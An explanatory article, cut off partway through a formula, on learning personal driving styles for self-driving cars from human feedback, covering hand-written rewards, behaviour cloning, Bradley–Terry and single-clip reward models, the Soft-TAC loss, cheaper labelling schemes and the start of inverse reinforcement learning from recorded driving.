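# Learning personal driving styles for self-driving cars from human feedback

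## Driving policies, rewards and driving style

Software controls a self-driving car's steering, acceleration and braking. Within the limits of safety and traffic law, it can drive at the speed limit or a little under it, keep a long or short gap to the vehicle ahead, and change lanes early or late. Human drivers differ in these choices, and a growing body of research tries to make a car drive like a particular person, or at least like a particular kind of driver. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Drive My Way* that existing systems typically offer only a few preset modes, such as "sport", "comfort" or "eco".

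Engineers can go further by training the software on people's preferences. People watch short clips of driving and say which they prefer, and the software learns from their answers. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is better known for its use in chatbots. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an early application to driving style in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained a simulated car to change lanes either cautiously or aggressively. One of their test scenes is simple enough to use for explaining most of the terms.

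### A car behind a stopped vehicle

The road has two lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 70 km/h. A car enters at 40 km/h and has to get round a stationary vehicle in its lane, 180 metres from the entrance.

At each moment the software works from a *state*, a list of numbers describing the situation. Here the state contains the car's speed and acceleration; the speed, acceleration and relative position of the nearest vehicles ahead in its own and the neighbouring lanes; and the number of vehicles and their average speed in every lane. The software uses the state to pick one of five *actions*: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, keep the lane, speed up or slow down. Other systems control the car more finely. The simulated car in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), for example, receives new throttle, brake and steering values twenty times a second.

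The *policy* is the rule that turns what the car observes into an action, or in some systems into a planned path. It is usually a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice. As the policy acts repeatedly, the car passes through a sequence of states called its *trajectory*. For example, the car approaches the stopped vehicle, moves over at some distance from it, and drives past.

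A *reward* is a number that scores each step of this. Engineers who write the reward by hand mostly combine terms for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, the four families into which Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the driving objectives in published formulas. Wang and colleagues used three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{collision}} + r_{\text{lane change}} + r_{\text{speed}}$$

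The collision term is −10 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise. The lane-change term is −1 whenever the car changes lane and 0 otherwise. It serves as a proxy for comfort because it discourages weaving. The speed term is the car's speed divided by the maximum permitted speed, $v/v_{\max}$, as long as the car stays between a minimum speed and that maximum. Outside that range, the term is negative, in proportion to the shortfall or excess. On the study's other test road, where the range is 80 to 120 km/h, driving at 130 km/h would give a speed term of −0.25 per step.

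If the car behind the stopped vehicle has reached 60 km/h, its speed term is 60/70, or 0.86. Its reward for the step is 0.86 if it keeps its lane and 0.86 − 1 = −0.14 if it changes lane, so changing lane can only increase its total reward through later steps. A car that stays in its lane must soon brake to a standstill, where $v/v_{\max}$ is zero, while a car in the free lane continues to earn 0.86 per step and makes up the lost point within two steps. The penalty for a collision is about equal to the reward for twelve steps at 60 km/h.

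### Learning from a reward, learning from drivers

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a policy so that later consequences count. The policy drives in a simulator, badly at first, and collects the reward of each step; a training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions which led to high totals become more probable. The total is a discounted sum,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

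where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below one. In the lane-changing study it was 0.99, so a point earned a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Nobody shows the car how to drive. Whatever the policy learns about good driving comes to it through the reward, and a great deal therefore hangs on how engineers arrive at that number.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses no reward. Engineers collect *demonstrations*, records of people driving, and train the policy to output what the person did in the same situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as an ordinary regression problem, from states to actions. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces the idea's use in driving to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned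 raw camera images into steering commands. A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that mistakes can build up over a drive. A small error puts the car in a position that none of the demonstrators was ever in, where the policy has less relevant training data and makes more errors.

For anyone interested in style there is a further difficulty, which comes from pooling many drivers. Say half of them pull out 80 metres before a stopped vehicle and half wait until 30 metres. A network that has to give one distance $m$, and whose training penalises the squared error, will minimise

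$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m-80)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-30)^2$$

and the minimum lies at $m = 55$, a distance that nobody chose. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) gives the general result. Where the demonstrated actions fall into separate clusters, the best answer under squared error is their mean, which need not match any action in the data, though in practice a network may settle on one cluster and lose the others. The mean can also be dangerous. If the stopped vehicle stands in the middle one of three lanes, and half the drivers pass it on the left and half on the right, the average steering angle points straight at it.

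A network that outputs probabilities for separate actions avoids this problem, but it learns the mix of all the drivers' styles, so it may drive cautiously one moment and hastily the next. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Driving Like Yourself* that most end-to-end systems, meaning single networks that go from sensor data to driving commands, learn one average style because their makers fit one model to all drivers. They present this as motivation for their work, not as a measured result, but the arithmetic gives good reason to believe it. A network that also receives the driver's identity or a style setting can avoid this averaging, because it has a way to keep the drivers apart.

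### What counts as a driving style

Psychologists studied driving style for decades before researchers tried to program it into cars. *A review of research on driving styles and road safety* (Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues, 2015) compares existing definitions and settles on a "habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a particular driver or group. The behaviour must recur across trips and differ between people or groups. If everybody slows down in fog, slowing down is not part of anyone's driving style, because the road conditions fully explain it. Many older definitions also require the driver to choose the style deliberately. Sagberg and colleagues sensibly drop that requirement, since much of what is characteristic in a person's driving is automatic.

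An automated car has no habits in this sense. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, apply the term "driving style" to the patterns of control that occupants perceive, namely speed, braking, following distance, overtaking and smoothness. A narrower definition is more useful for deciding which human patterns a car may adopt. Under this definition, a driving style is a driver's habitual choices among acceptable ways to drive, such as speed, following distance and the timing of lane changes.

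Driving style is what a driver routinely does with their skill, which is how well they can see, decide and control the vehicle. Both are stable and vary from person to person. Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017), in *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, do not consider a panic reaction in a sudden emergency part of a driver's style. Style and skill are not fully separate, because a driver who merges poorly may come to avoid merging. Sagberg and colleagues therefore treat style as partly a product of skill.

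Driving style, by definition, lasts longer than a mood. In *Drive My Way*, Wang and colleagues learn a driver's long-term habits from recorded driving and profile data, and treat remarks like "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work" separately, as instructions for the moment. It is less certain how stable a person's style is. In the simulator experiment of *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, 13 participants kept one style throughout and 10 shifted. Eight of those ten moved only between neighbouring categories, such as moderate and aggressive, which may be due more to where the researchers drew the boundaries than to changes in the driving. The other two swung between aggressive and conservative. However, Itkonen and colleagues cite a study in an instrumented car in which following behaviour varied much more between drivers than within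 them. Together, these findings suggest that style is a tendency with some variation around it, so one drive is a poor sample.

Rule-breaking is the hardest thing to separate from style, because the psychological literature mostly doesn't separate them. Sagberg and colleagues include habitually running red lights among their examples of specific styles. *A Systematic Methodology to Evaluate Prediction Models for Driving Style Classification* quotes an older definition that includes a "propensity to commit traffic violations". Including violations makes sense for researchers who want to explain crashes. Engineers tend to use stricter definitions. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines styles as variations shaped by habit "while adhering to safety standards". The word "acceptable" in the narrower definition reflects a similar decision about what to count as style, which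 no study of drivers could have settled.

A driver who always follows one second behind the vehicle ahead, which is about 17 metres at 60 km/h and 33 metres at 120 km/h, clearly has a driving style in the psychologists' sense. Itkonen and colleagues had 15 people follow the same simulated vehicle for roughly 30 kilometres each and found that they differed along a trade-off, from staying close and driving jerkily to staying further back and driving smoothly. They call this "intensive" and "calm" driving, and point out that a word like "tailgating" already implies a judgement. They also report that earlier work has usually linked shorter gaps with a record of collisions and violations. Sagberg and colleagues add that the gap people find comfortable depends partly on what is normal in their country or region.

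Keeping a one-second gap can be a fault in a person and still, as far as reaction time goes, a tolerable style in a car that copies it. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind stays clear only if its driver reacts in less time than the gap. One second leaves an alert person little margin and a distracted person none, but a computer that reacts in a fraction of a second has some margin at the same distance. Even so, the driver in front may still feel crowded, and the law may also restrict following distance. Somebody has to set a standard for whether a car may keep a one-second gap, because a person's habit shows only how that person drives.

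### Why style is hard to write as a formula

The hand-written reward in the lane-changing study barely distinguishes between driving styles. If two cars pass the stopped vehicle at a steady 60 km/h and differ only in that one changes lanes ten steps later, their speed terms are identical. Each car loses one point for its lane change, but discounting reduces the later penalty by $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.1. The later, pushier lane change therefore scores slightly higher than the cautious one, for a reason unrelated to how anyone likes to drive.

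An engineer can add a reward term for driving style. Liu and colleagues wrote a rule that scores aggressiveness. The score rises with speed and throttle and, when another vehicle is within 20 metres, also with closeness to that vehicle and deviation from the lane. The rule is reasonable and lets a computer easily compare thousands of driving samples, but it can score the same following habit differently at different speeds. A driver who stays one second behind the vehicle ahead is 14 metres away at 50 km/h, so the closeness term raises the score. At 120 km/h the gap is 33 metres, and the term does not apply. Liu and colleagues let users change the rule or replace it with human labels.

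A better rule would measure the gap in seconds, but it would also have to account for rain, lorries, traffic in the next lane, and so on. Even speed is hard to interpret, since 80 km/h may be aggressive on a city street and conservative on a motorway, as Dong and colleagues observe. They rescale each measurement relative to those of all the recorded drivers on the same route. This helps, but it requires data from many people for every kind of road, and someone still has to decide how to weigh a little extra speed against slightly harsher braking.

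A person who can't write a reward formula for the driving style they want may still be able to watch two clips and say which is closer to it. Engineers can start with a policy that already drives competently and collect people's judgements of short clips of its driving. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the policy further, using the reward model's score instead of a hand-written reward, until its driving moves towards the style people prefer.

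## The reward model and its cross-entropy loss

Engineers fit the reward model much like any network that predicts labels, by adjusting its weights to better predict people's answers. The meaning of its score depends on the question people answered and the penalty for a poor prediction.

### Collecting comparisons

The clips come from the base policy, which is the driving policy before any fine-tuning towards a style. For the lane-changing study, Wang and colleagues ran their base policy in the simulator and collected 6,000 sets of clips. Each clip lasts five seconds on the road with the stopped vehicle and eight seconds on the faster road, where the car meets moving traffic. The evaluators watch a clip as a video, and the reward model receives it as a list of the states the car passed through.

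The clips shown to evaluators and the states given to the reward model don't contain the same information. The states describe vehicles behind the car only through the vehicle count and average speed of their lane. An evaluator may reject a clip because the car cuts in front of someone, and the reward model has no good way to learn that reason from the states.

An evaluator watches two randomly drawn clips and picks one or abstains. Wang and colleagues showed the clips to people who like cautious lane changes and to people who like aggressive ones, and fitted a separate reward model to each group's answers. In over 90% of cases, the cautious evaluators favoured lane changes made more than 40 metres behind the vehicle ahead, while the aggressive evaluators favoured closer ones in over 85% of cases.

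The procedure follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between clips only one to two seconds long. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Paid workers took three to five seconds on average to answer. One task amounted to learning a driving style. From roughly 1,300 comparisons made by the researchers themselves, a policy for the racing game *Enduro* learned to keep its car level with the other cars for much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

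Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. A lane change takes several seconds to watch, so driving studies can hardly use clips as short as theirs. Christiano and colleagues also kept asking for comparisons as the policy improved, whereas Wang and colleagues collected all their comparisons from the base policy.

### The penalty for a poor prediction

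Suppose the network gives a probability $p$ to the label that the evaluator then chose. The cross-entropy loss for that label is

$$-\log p$$

with the natural logarithm. It is zero if the network gave the label a probability of 1, and it rises to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, to 0.69 at 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.01. Training adds up the losses over all labels and changes the network's weights so that the total falls. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) uses the statisticians' name for the same quantity, negative log-likelihood. Minimising it means looking for the network under which the recorded answers were most probable.

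The logarithm has a useful property when people waver. Say an evaluator sees the same two clips ten times and picks clip A seven times. The average loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is now the probability that the network gives to A. The minimum lies at exactly $p = 0.7$, with an average loss of 0.61. A network that put A at 0.99 would do well on seven answers and so badly on the other three that its average would be 1.39. The loss therefore rewards probabilities that match how often people make each choice. If engineers merely counted wrong guesses, a network could do equally well with any probability for A above one half.

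Engineers can apply this penalty to two predictions. In the pairwise form, the network predicts which of two clips the evaluator will choose. In the single-clip form, it predicts whether the evaluator will approve of a clip.

### The pairwise form

Christiano and colleagues use the pairwise form. Their reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to every step of a clip, and the score of the clip is the sum

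$$R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

over its states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The probability that the evaluator prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference grows. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess use the same model to convert a difference in points into odds of winning. The loss is $-\log P(A \succ B)$ if the evaluator chose A and $-\log P(B \succ A)$ if the evaluator chose B.

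If clip A has a score of 1.2 and clip B has a score of 0.4, the logistic function turns the difference of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that the evaluator chooses A. The same difference is a lead of about 140 points on the Elo scale. If the evaluator chooses A, the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the evaluator chooses B, which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17.

Training needs to know which way to move the scores and how hard, and calculus gives a simple answer. After a choice of A, the slope of the loss is

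$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R(A)} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R(B)} = 1-p$$

with $p = P(A \succ B)$. Training moves against the slope, so it raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, in proportion to 0.31. After a choice of B, it lowers A's score and raises B's in proportion to 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, a choice of A takes the scores from 1.2 and 0.4 to about 1.36 and 0.24, and the probability of A rises from 0.69 to 0.75. A choice of B takes them to about 0.86 and 0.74, and the probability of A drops to 0.53. An answer that the model expected changes little, and a surprising one changes a lot.

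Training changes the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so changing one clip's score also changes the scores of similar clips. The reward model can therefore score driving that nobody has judged. Because a clip's score is a plain sum over its steps, a choice of A pushes the score of every step in A up equally, whether the evaluator liked the early lane change or the gentle acceleration afterwards. The network can learn which one mattered only from other comparisons in which one clip has the early lane change and the other has the gentle acceleration.

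Summing also assumes that evaluators don't care when in the clip something happens. Christiano and colleagues point this out and mention discounting as a reasonable alternative. If most steps earn a positive reward, a longer clip gets a higher sum just by being longer, so the two clips being compared should have the same length.

### The single-clip form

Wang and colleagues show evaluators pairs of clips but train their reward model on one clip at a time. For a cautious evaluator, a clip gets the label $y = 1$ if its driving is conservative and $y = 0$ if it is aggressive, and the other way round for an evaluator with the opposite taste. If $p_i$ is the probability of "preferred" that the network gives to clip $i$, the loss is

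$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a regularisation term that guards against overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training clips and does badly on new ones.

The network in this study is an LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads the states of a clip in order and updates an internal memory of eight numbers at each one, so its output can depend on how the drive unfolded as well as on where it ended. A standard formula converts its two outputs, one for "preferred" and one for "not preferred", into probabilities. A single LSTM layer of this size, reading the study's states, has fewer than a thousand adjustable weights. This limits overfitting but also makes it hard to represent preferences that depend on many fine distinctions.

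Call the two outputs $z_1$ and $z_0$. The probability of "preferred" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}}$$

which is the logistic function again. The pairwise form applies it to the difference between a clip and its rival. The single-clip form applies it to the clip's own score, as though every clip in the data had competed against the same imaginary clip with a score of zero. The real clips competed against each other, though, and this can cause trouble.

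A cautious evaluator might compare three lane changes in pairs, made 20, 35 and 60 metres behind the car ahead, and always pick the one made at the longer distance. The computer labels the winner of each comparison 1 and the loser 0.

| Lane change | Result of comparisons | Labels | Best single-clip probability | Possible pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | lost both | 0, 0 | 0 | −2 |
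| 35 m | beat 20 m, lost to 60 m | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60 m | won both | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |

The evaluator has been consistent, yet the two labels for the 35-metre clip contradict each other. The classifier's best prediction for that clip is 0.5, so these two labels alone add at least 2 × 0.69 = 1.39 to its loss, however long it trains. The pairwise scores in the last column give a total loss of 0.27 over the three comparisons, and this loss falls towards zero as the scores move further apart.

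The classifier still puts the three clips in the right order, but the 35-metre clip's probability of 0.5 depends on the clips it is compared with as well as on the clip itself. If the base policy usually changes lanes late, so that nine in ten of those comparisons are with 20-metre clips, the best probability becomes 0.9, though the evaluator's taste is the same. With many clips and random pairs, a classifier trained this way learns roughly what share of the other clips each one would beat. With few pairs, it can get the order wrong. If a 35-metre clip is compared only with 20-metre clips and a 50-metre clip only with 60-metre ones, the labels rank 35 metres above 50. In the pairwise form, both results would count as evidence that a longer distance is better.

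Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that when a method turns comparisons into "win" and "loss" labels, a trajectory's label may depend on which trajectory it was compared with. This probably had little effect in the 2024 study, because the evaluators' choices divided fairly cleanly at about 40 metres and the network mainly had to tell near from far. It would matter more for a passenger who wants the car to move over at 45 metres and finds 60 too timid.

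An engineer can turn a classifier into a reward by using either the probability of "preferred", which never exceeds 1, or the difference $z_1 - z_0$, which has no limit. With the probability, a lane change at 60 metres and one at 80 metres may both score about 0.99, so the policy gains almost nothing from the longer distance. This can help when nobody wants the car to become ever more cautious.

### What choices leave open

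Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the worked example gives 101.2 and 100.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the prediction stays the same. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues set it by shifting and rescaling the model's output so that its mean is zero and its spread is constant. The choice of zero point can matter, because adding a constant to the reward at every step can change what a policy learns when its actions affect how long a drive lasts.

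The same freedom exists for each scene separately if both clips in every comparison start from the same situation. Suppose evaluators compare lane changes behind a stopped lorry only with each other, and lane changes in flowing traffic only with each other. Any amount that the reward model adds equally to the scores of all the lorry clips then cancels out, so the data do not determine whether a good drive past the lorry deserves a higher score than a good drive in flowing traffic.

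The scale of the reward depends on how often the evaluator picks the lower-scoring clip. Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.8 keeps the clips in the same order but raises the probability of A from 0.69 to 0.83. If the evaluator chooses A about 69 times in 100, cross-entropy is lowest when the scores differ by 0.8; for 83 times in 100, the difference is 1.6.

This works only if the assumption about noise is right. One passenger may care a great deal about following distance but judge it badly from a video, while another hardly cares but judges it accurately. The second passenger will choose more consistently, which produces larger differences in score. There is also no finite best scale for a perfectly consistent evaluator, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. The scores then stop growing only because of regularisation or because training ends.

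### Inconsistent evaluators and ties

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person gives each clip a single score and chooses the lower-scored clip less often as the difference in scores grows. The probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C therefore determine the probability of preferring A to C. If the first two are both 0.69, each score difference is about 0.8, the differences add up to 1.6, and the model must predict 0.83 for A over C.

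People don't always behave like this. An evaluator might prefer A to B because it is faster, B to C because it keeps a longer gap, and C to A because it is smoother. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If these are the only data, the model does best by giving all three clips the same score and predicting 0.5 for each comparison. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes Bradley–Terry as a widely used but approximate model of human data, which seems fair.

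Pooling different people's choices averages their preferences, as it does in behaviour cloning. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators always choose the early lane change and 40 always choose the late one. The reward model fits a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, which represents a mild preference for early lane changes that no evaluator has. Wang and colleagues avoided the most obvious case of this by keeping cautious and aggressive evaluators separate.

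Some mistakes have nothing to do with how close the clips are, because people look away or press the wrong button. Under plain Bradley–Terry, if the model puts A ahead by 8 and the evaluator picks B, the loss is 8, and this one slip can outweigh dozens of careful answers. Christiano and colleagues assume instead that people answer at random 10% of the time. The prediction becomes

$$0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

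which can't go below 0.05 or above 0.95. The largest possible loss is then $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.

Ties raise a practical question about what to record. Christiano and colleagues offered their evaluators four answers: the left clip, the right clip, equally good, or impossible to compare. They dropped pairs that people couldn't compare. An "equally good" answer got a label split half and half between the clips, which gives a loss of

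$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log P(B \succ A)$$

with its minimum where the scores are equal. In the worked example, this would pull A's score down and B's up in proportion to 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19.

In the lane-changing study, evaluators abstain both when they find two clips equally good and when they can't decide, and the pair drops out of the training data. This keeps the labels clear but loses useful information, since a passenger who doesn't mind whether the car moves over at 50 or 60 metres suggests where the reward should be flat. Wang and colleagues also report that evaluators tended to avoid marking abnormal lane changes and possible collisions, so the reward model has few examples of the driving that matters most for safety.

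### A loss that resists wrong labels

Most work on learning rewards from comparisons still uses Bradley–Terry with cross-entropy, according to Muslimani and colleagues, who propose an alternative and test it on driving. They start from the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's choices. The researchers go through all the comparisons and check whether the trajectory that the person preferred also has the higher total reward. If there are no ties, and $P$ comparisons agree while $Q$ disagree, the coefficient is

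$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

It runs from −1 to 1. A reward function that agrees with nine choices out of ten gets 0.8.

Training can't use this count directly. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every comparison on the same side, so the count stays put and has no slope to follow. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC. The loss for one comparison is

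$$1 - y\tanh\big(\alpha\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if the person chose B. The function tanh is another S-shaped curve, from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. In the experiments $\alpha$ was 1. For the scores 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.34 if the evaluator chose A and 1.66 if the evaluator chose B.

With $\alpha = 1$, the Soft-TAC loss is twice the probability that a Bradley–Terry model with doubled scores would give to the clip the person did *not* choose. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a probability, but Soft-TAC does not, so its loss can never exceed 2. Soft-TAC is also much less affected by answers that strongly contradict the model's scores. If the model scores A 4 points above B and the evaluator picks B, the slope of the loss is 0.98 under cross-entropy, close to its maximum of 1, but only about 0.001 under Soft-TAC, so the answer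 has hardly any effect.

Playing down surprising answers helps if the evaluator made a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as $\alpha$ grows without limit, wrong labels don't change which reward function is best, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some reward function the model can represent agrees with all the correct labels. But an answer can also be surprising because the reward model is wrong, and Soft-TAC plays down those answers too. It also discards the information in how often an evaluator's answers vary. If an evaluator picks A seven times out of ten, the average Soft-TAC loss for that pair keeps falling as A's lead grows, whereas the average cross-entropy loss is lowest at the lead that predicts a 70% chance of picking A.

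Muslimani and colleagues compared the losses in *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game, by learning reward functions for fast, aggressive and timid driving. For fast driving, they used lap times rather than human judgments as labels. They took 56 laps driven by the game's built-in opponents and counted the quicker of two laps as preferred, which gave 1,429 comparisons. For aggressive and timid driving, experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked them in small groups, one for each type of car, which gave 118 comparisons.

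The reward model was a weighted sum of features, not a deep network. For fast driving, training adjusted only the weight on progress along the track. For the other two styles, it adjusted the weights on overtaking and on collisions. All other terms of the game's hand-written reward stayed the same. The researchers then trained new policies on each reward and tested them with all 552 cars in the game.

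| | Default reward | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: weight on progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Fast: average lap time (seconds) | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |
| Aggressive: weight on overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Timid: size of collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Soft-TAC did clearly better on speed. Its aggressive cars left the track significantly more often than those trained with cross-entropy, but they didn't overtake significantly more or finish higher. Its timid cars were more careful than those trained on the default reward, but their advantage over the cross-entropy cars was just short of statistically significant. For both comparisons, the researchers used the policies that best showed the intended style, which they had picked during training by the same rule for every method.

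For aggressive driving, both losses learned a collision penalty near zero and a positive weight for overtaking. For timid driving, both learned a weight of zero for overtaking and penalised collisions. In each of the three styles, the two methods gave weight to the same terms, but Soft-TAC's weights were 2 to 14 times larger. The size of the weights affected driving on the track because the learned terms had to compete with the fixed ones.

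A toy example in the same paper illustrates this. Five items have the feature values 0 to 4, the reward is the feature times a single weight $w$, and one of five comparisons carries the wrong label. Cross-entropy has its minimum at a weight of about 0.53. Training with Soft-TAC took the weight to about 2.3, and a still larger weight would have lowered its loss further. Muslimani and colleagues say the wrong label limits cross-entropy, which is true in a sense, but any positive weight ranks the five items correctly. The racing results are therefore better evidence that Soft-TAC strengthens the learned preference than that it makes the preference more accurate. An engineer could also multiply a cross-entropy reward by a constant, but would have to choose the constant.

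In three simpler simulated tasks with human labels, Soft-TAC had the better average each time, but none of the differences on the main measures was statistically significant. The racing experts treated collisions and leaving the track as signs of an aggressive style. On a public road these are failures, so a reward model for passengers would have to detect aggression in acceptable driving.

### Cheaper labels

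Because people's time is scarce, researchers have found several ways to get more comparisons out of it. An expert who ranks five races implicitly makes ten comparisons, which is how Muslimani and colleagues got 118 comparisons from 79 races. Ratings can yield even more. For one of the simpler tasks, the same group used existing data in which each person had rated about 160 clips, and paired clips with different ratings to get nearly 10,000 comparisons per person. However, this requires people to rate consistently from the first clip to the last, a difficulty that led Christiano and colleagues to prefer comparisons.

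In an early application to traffic, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) tried to make the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car behave believably. Their system, TrafficRLHF, generated five possible continuations of each of 500 recorded street scenes. An evaluator picked only the most realistic one, which gave four comparisons, each between the winner and one of the losers. If none looked realistic, the real recording counted as the winner. Cao and colleagues trained with the pairwise loss but averaged the reward over each clip instead of summing it, so that length wouldn't matter.

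Four comparisons from one choice are worth less than four separate answers, because a single slip makes them all doubtful. A stricter treatment would predict the choice among all five versions at once, with the probability

$$\frac{e^{R(S_1)}}{e^{R(S_1)} + e^{R(S_2)} + \dots + e^{R(S_5)}}$$

for the winner $S_1$, and take the cross-entropy of that. Even so, the cheap labels were useful. After fine-tuning with the reward model, the share of simulated vehicles that crashed or left the road fell from 27% to 5% in one test. Cao and colleagues used a reward model trained on only 200 samples, since its accuracy levelled off quickly and became more erratic with more data, possibly because of overfitting.

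Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) automated most of the judging in *Gen-Drive*. Their planner generates many possible futures for a scene, including the car's own path, and a reward model picks among them. To train the reward model with the pairwise loss, they generated 32 plans for each scene and compared them two at a time. Simple checks settled the easy cases, such as when one plan led to a collision or off the road. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that can read images, judged the remaining pairs using a camera picture and a map of each plan.

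In this way Huang and colleagues collected 250,000 comparisons, 50 for each of 5,000 scenes. A person taking four seconds per comparison would need about 280 hours to make that many. Fine-tuning the planner with the resulting reward model raised its score on a standard planning test from 0.826 to 0.863, compared with 0.855 for fine-tuning with a hand-written one. But the prompt asked GPT-4o to judge from its general knowledge of how people drive, so its answers don't reflect how any particular passenger likes to travel.

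## Learning the reward from driving instead of from judgements

"Human driving data" can mean a record of how a person drove, or a person's judgement of driving that someone or something else did. In their lane-changing study, Wang and colleagues use the term "human-driven behavioral data" for people's judgements of simulated clips. They preferred these judgements partly because recordings from real roads and driving simulators are difficult and expensive to get.

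A recording of someone driving shows what the driver did, but not the alternatives they turned down. If a driver pulls out 60 metres before a stopped vehicle, for example, anyone learning from the demonstration has to work out what else the car could have done. This problem does not arise when an evaluator picks one clip over another, because the engineers know both options.

Another weakness of judgements is that a choice between clips reveals how someone wants to be driven only if the clips convey what that person would notice in the car. Suppose an evaluator compares two overhead clips of a car slowing from 60 to 30 km/h. In one it brakes at 2 m/s², taking 4.2 seconds and 52 metres, and in the other at 4 m/s², taking 2.1 seconds and 26 metres. From above, the second car just seems to slow down a little later, but its passenger would be pushed hard against the seat belt. The evaluator may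 well pick the second clip because the car makes better progress, and the reward model then learns to favour hard braking, even though the evaluator would hate it as a passenger.

In the lane-changing study, the policy's own commands to speed up or slow down are always 2 m/s², so the clips gave evaluators little chance to express a view on braking. A driver feels every touch of the brake, which is a good reason to try learning from demonstrations.

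### Inferring a reward from a driver's path

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and looks for a reward under which that driving makes sense, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and learns to drive from it. Behaviour cloning uses the same recordings but copies the driver's actions. A reward can be more useful in a scene that nobody recorded, because a driver's dislike of short gaps, for example, may still apply there even if no recorded action fits.

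Many rewards can explain the same driving. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every path equally good, so it is consistent with anything a driver does. The maximum-entropy method deals with this ambiguity by assigning a probability to every path. It uses the most spread-out distribution under which the average path resembles the driver's in speed, comfort, risk and so on. In that distribution, a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

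*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applies the method to individual drivers. The data come from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle movements recorded on American roads. The study uses 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 and cuts each vehicle's passage into five-second pieces.

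For each piece, the computer generates candidate trajectories, the paths the driver might have taken instead. It combines eleven final speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, with up to three lanes, and draws a smooth curve to each target, giving at most 33 candidates. It then simulates each one. The surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths but brake if the candidate brings a vehicle too close in front of them.

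The researchers describe every candidate by eight features: speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), risk in front, risk behind, collision, and how much braking the car forces on others. The front risk is $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the gap in seconds. It is 0.37 at one second and 0.14 at two, whatever the speed, so it avoids the trouble with rules that measure closeness in metres. Huang and colleagues add up each feature over the five seconds and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The reward of a path $\zeta$ is a weighted sum of its features,

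$$R(\zeta) = \sum_k \theta_k f_k(\zeta)$$

and the weights $\theta_k$ are what the method has to learn for each driver. Only the collision weight is fixed, at −10. The probability of the path the driver took is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{R(\zeta_i)}}$$

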